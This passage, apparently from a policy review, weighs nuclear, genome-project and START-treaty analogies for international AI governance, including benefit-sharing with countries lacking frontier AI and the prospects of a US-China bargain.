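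Companies build the leading AI models, whereas governments built the first nuclear reactors. Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a government can still tell a company whom it may supply, as the United States did to Anthropic in June. The harder problem is that the companies understand the technology better than the officials who would have to negotiate over it.

Another criticism is that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima. The Baruch Plan still failed, so a shared sense of danger is not enough to secure a treaty, though it may be necessary.

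The objection about speed has no good answer. Nearly 23 years passed between Hiroshima and the opening of the NPT for signature. An AI agreement reached in a tenth of that time would still arrive several generations of models late.

Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn against approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a persuasive reason to study nuclear history but a much weaker reason to copy nuclear institutions, which Hatz does not recommend. Most of the works in the review contain lessons from the nuclear case, which is unsurprising because the review selected works written to draw such lessons.

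*A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* (Coral, July 2024) calls nuclear weapons a "counter-productive analogy" and proposes the Human Genome Project instead. From 1990 to 2003, publicly funded laboratories in several countries sequenced the human genome and put the results online, usually within a day. A private company tried to finish first and sell access, but the public release limited what it could charge for.

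The genome project is a better model than the NPT for datasets in neglected languages or AI tools for farmers, where openness does a lot of good and little harm. But the project did not require anyone to show restraint, because a human genetic sequence is not a weapon. Within biology, the sequences of dangerous viruses are a harder comparison, and governments are still arguing over who should get access to them and on what terms.

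### Countries without frontier AI, and China

For most governments *V*, the value of going alone, is low because they could not train a leading model soon. They should be fairly easy to recruit, and they can offer more than a promise not to build such a model. They can stop smugglers from re-exporting chips, guard the data centres on their territory, check who rents them, and prosecute people who misuse models. A supplier that wants restraint from Malaysia or Qatar should ask for these measures, because they are demanding enough to show commitment and fairly easy to check.

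A similar offer to China would achieve much less. Chinese models are only about three months behind the best released models, so hosted access to American ones would add little, and the Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept access that the United States could cut off. China lacks chips, but sharing those would give the most help to a rival programme. In the model's terms, *B* is low for anything safe to share, and *V* and *S* are both high.

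The START treaties, which cut American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear arsenals, are a closer precedent than the NPT. Each side got the other's restraint, not its technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two countries checked each other with inspections, satellites and exchanges of data. The treaties were fragile. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in the last treaty in 2023, although both countries said they would keep to its limits.

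Such treaties became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude from this that the United States and China are unlikely to agree on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. They also warn that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan did. An American government with 78 percent of new computing power will be tempted to propose such a plan.

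Openness between the two countries, such as an exchange of test results, could either ease a race or intensify it. In the formal model of *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, states that learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but drastically reduce safety if they turn out to be close. The two governments would therefore do better to agree on limits before they share results.

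Dennis and colleagues see a limited role for sharing benefits even here. If the United States gained a very large lead, it might reassure China that its basic economic and security interests were safe by sharing some benefits under strict conditions. Such an offer would be politically difficult in Washington and would have to include more than money.

A bargain with China also affects what suppliers can offer everyone else. As long as Chinese companies release weights about three months behind the frontier, an American-led agreement that offers hosted models can give its members only about a three-month advantage over countries that refuse to sign. China's draft export controls might lengthen that advantage, but China would decide by how much.
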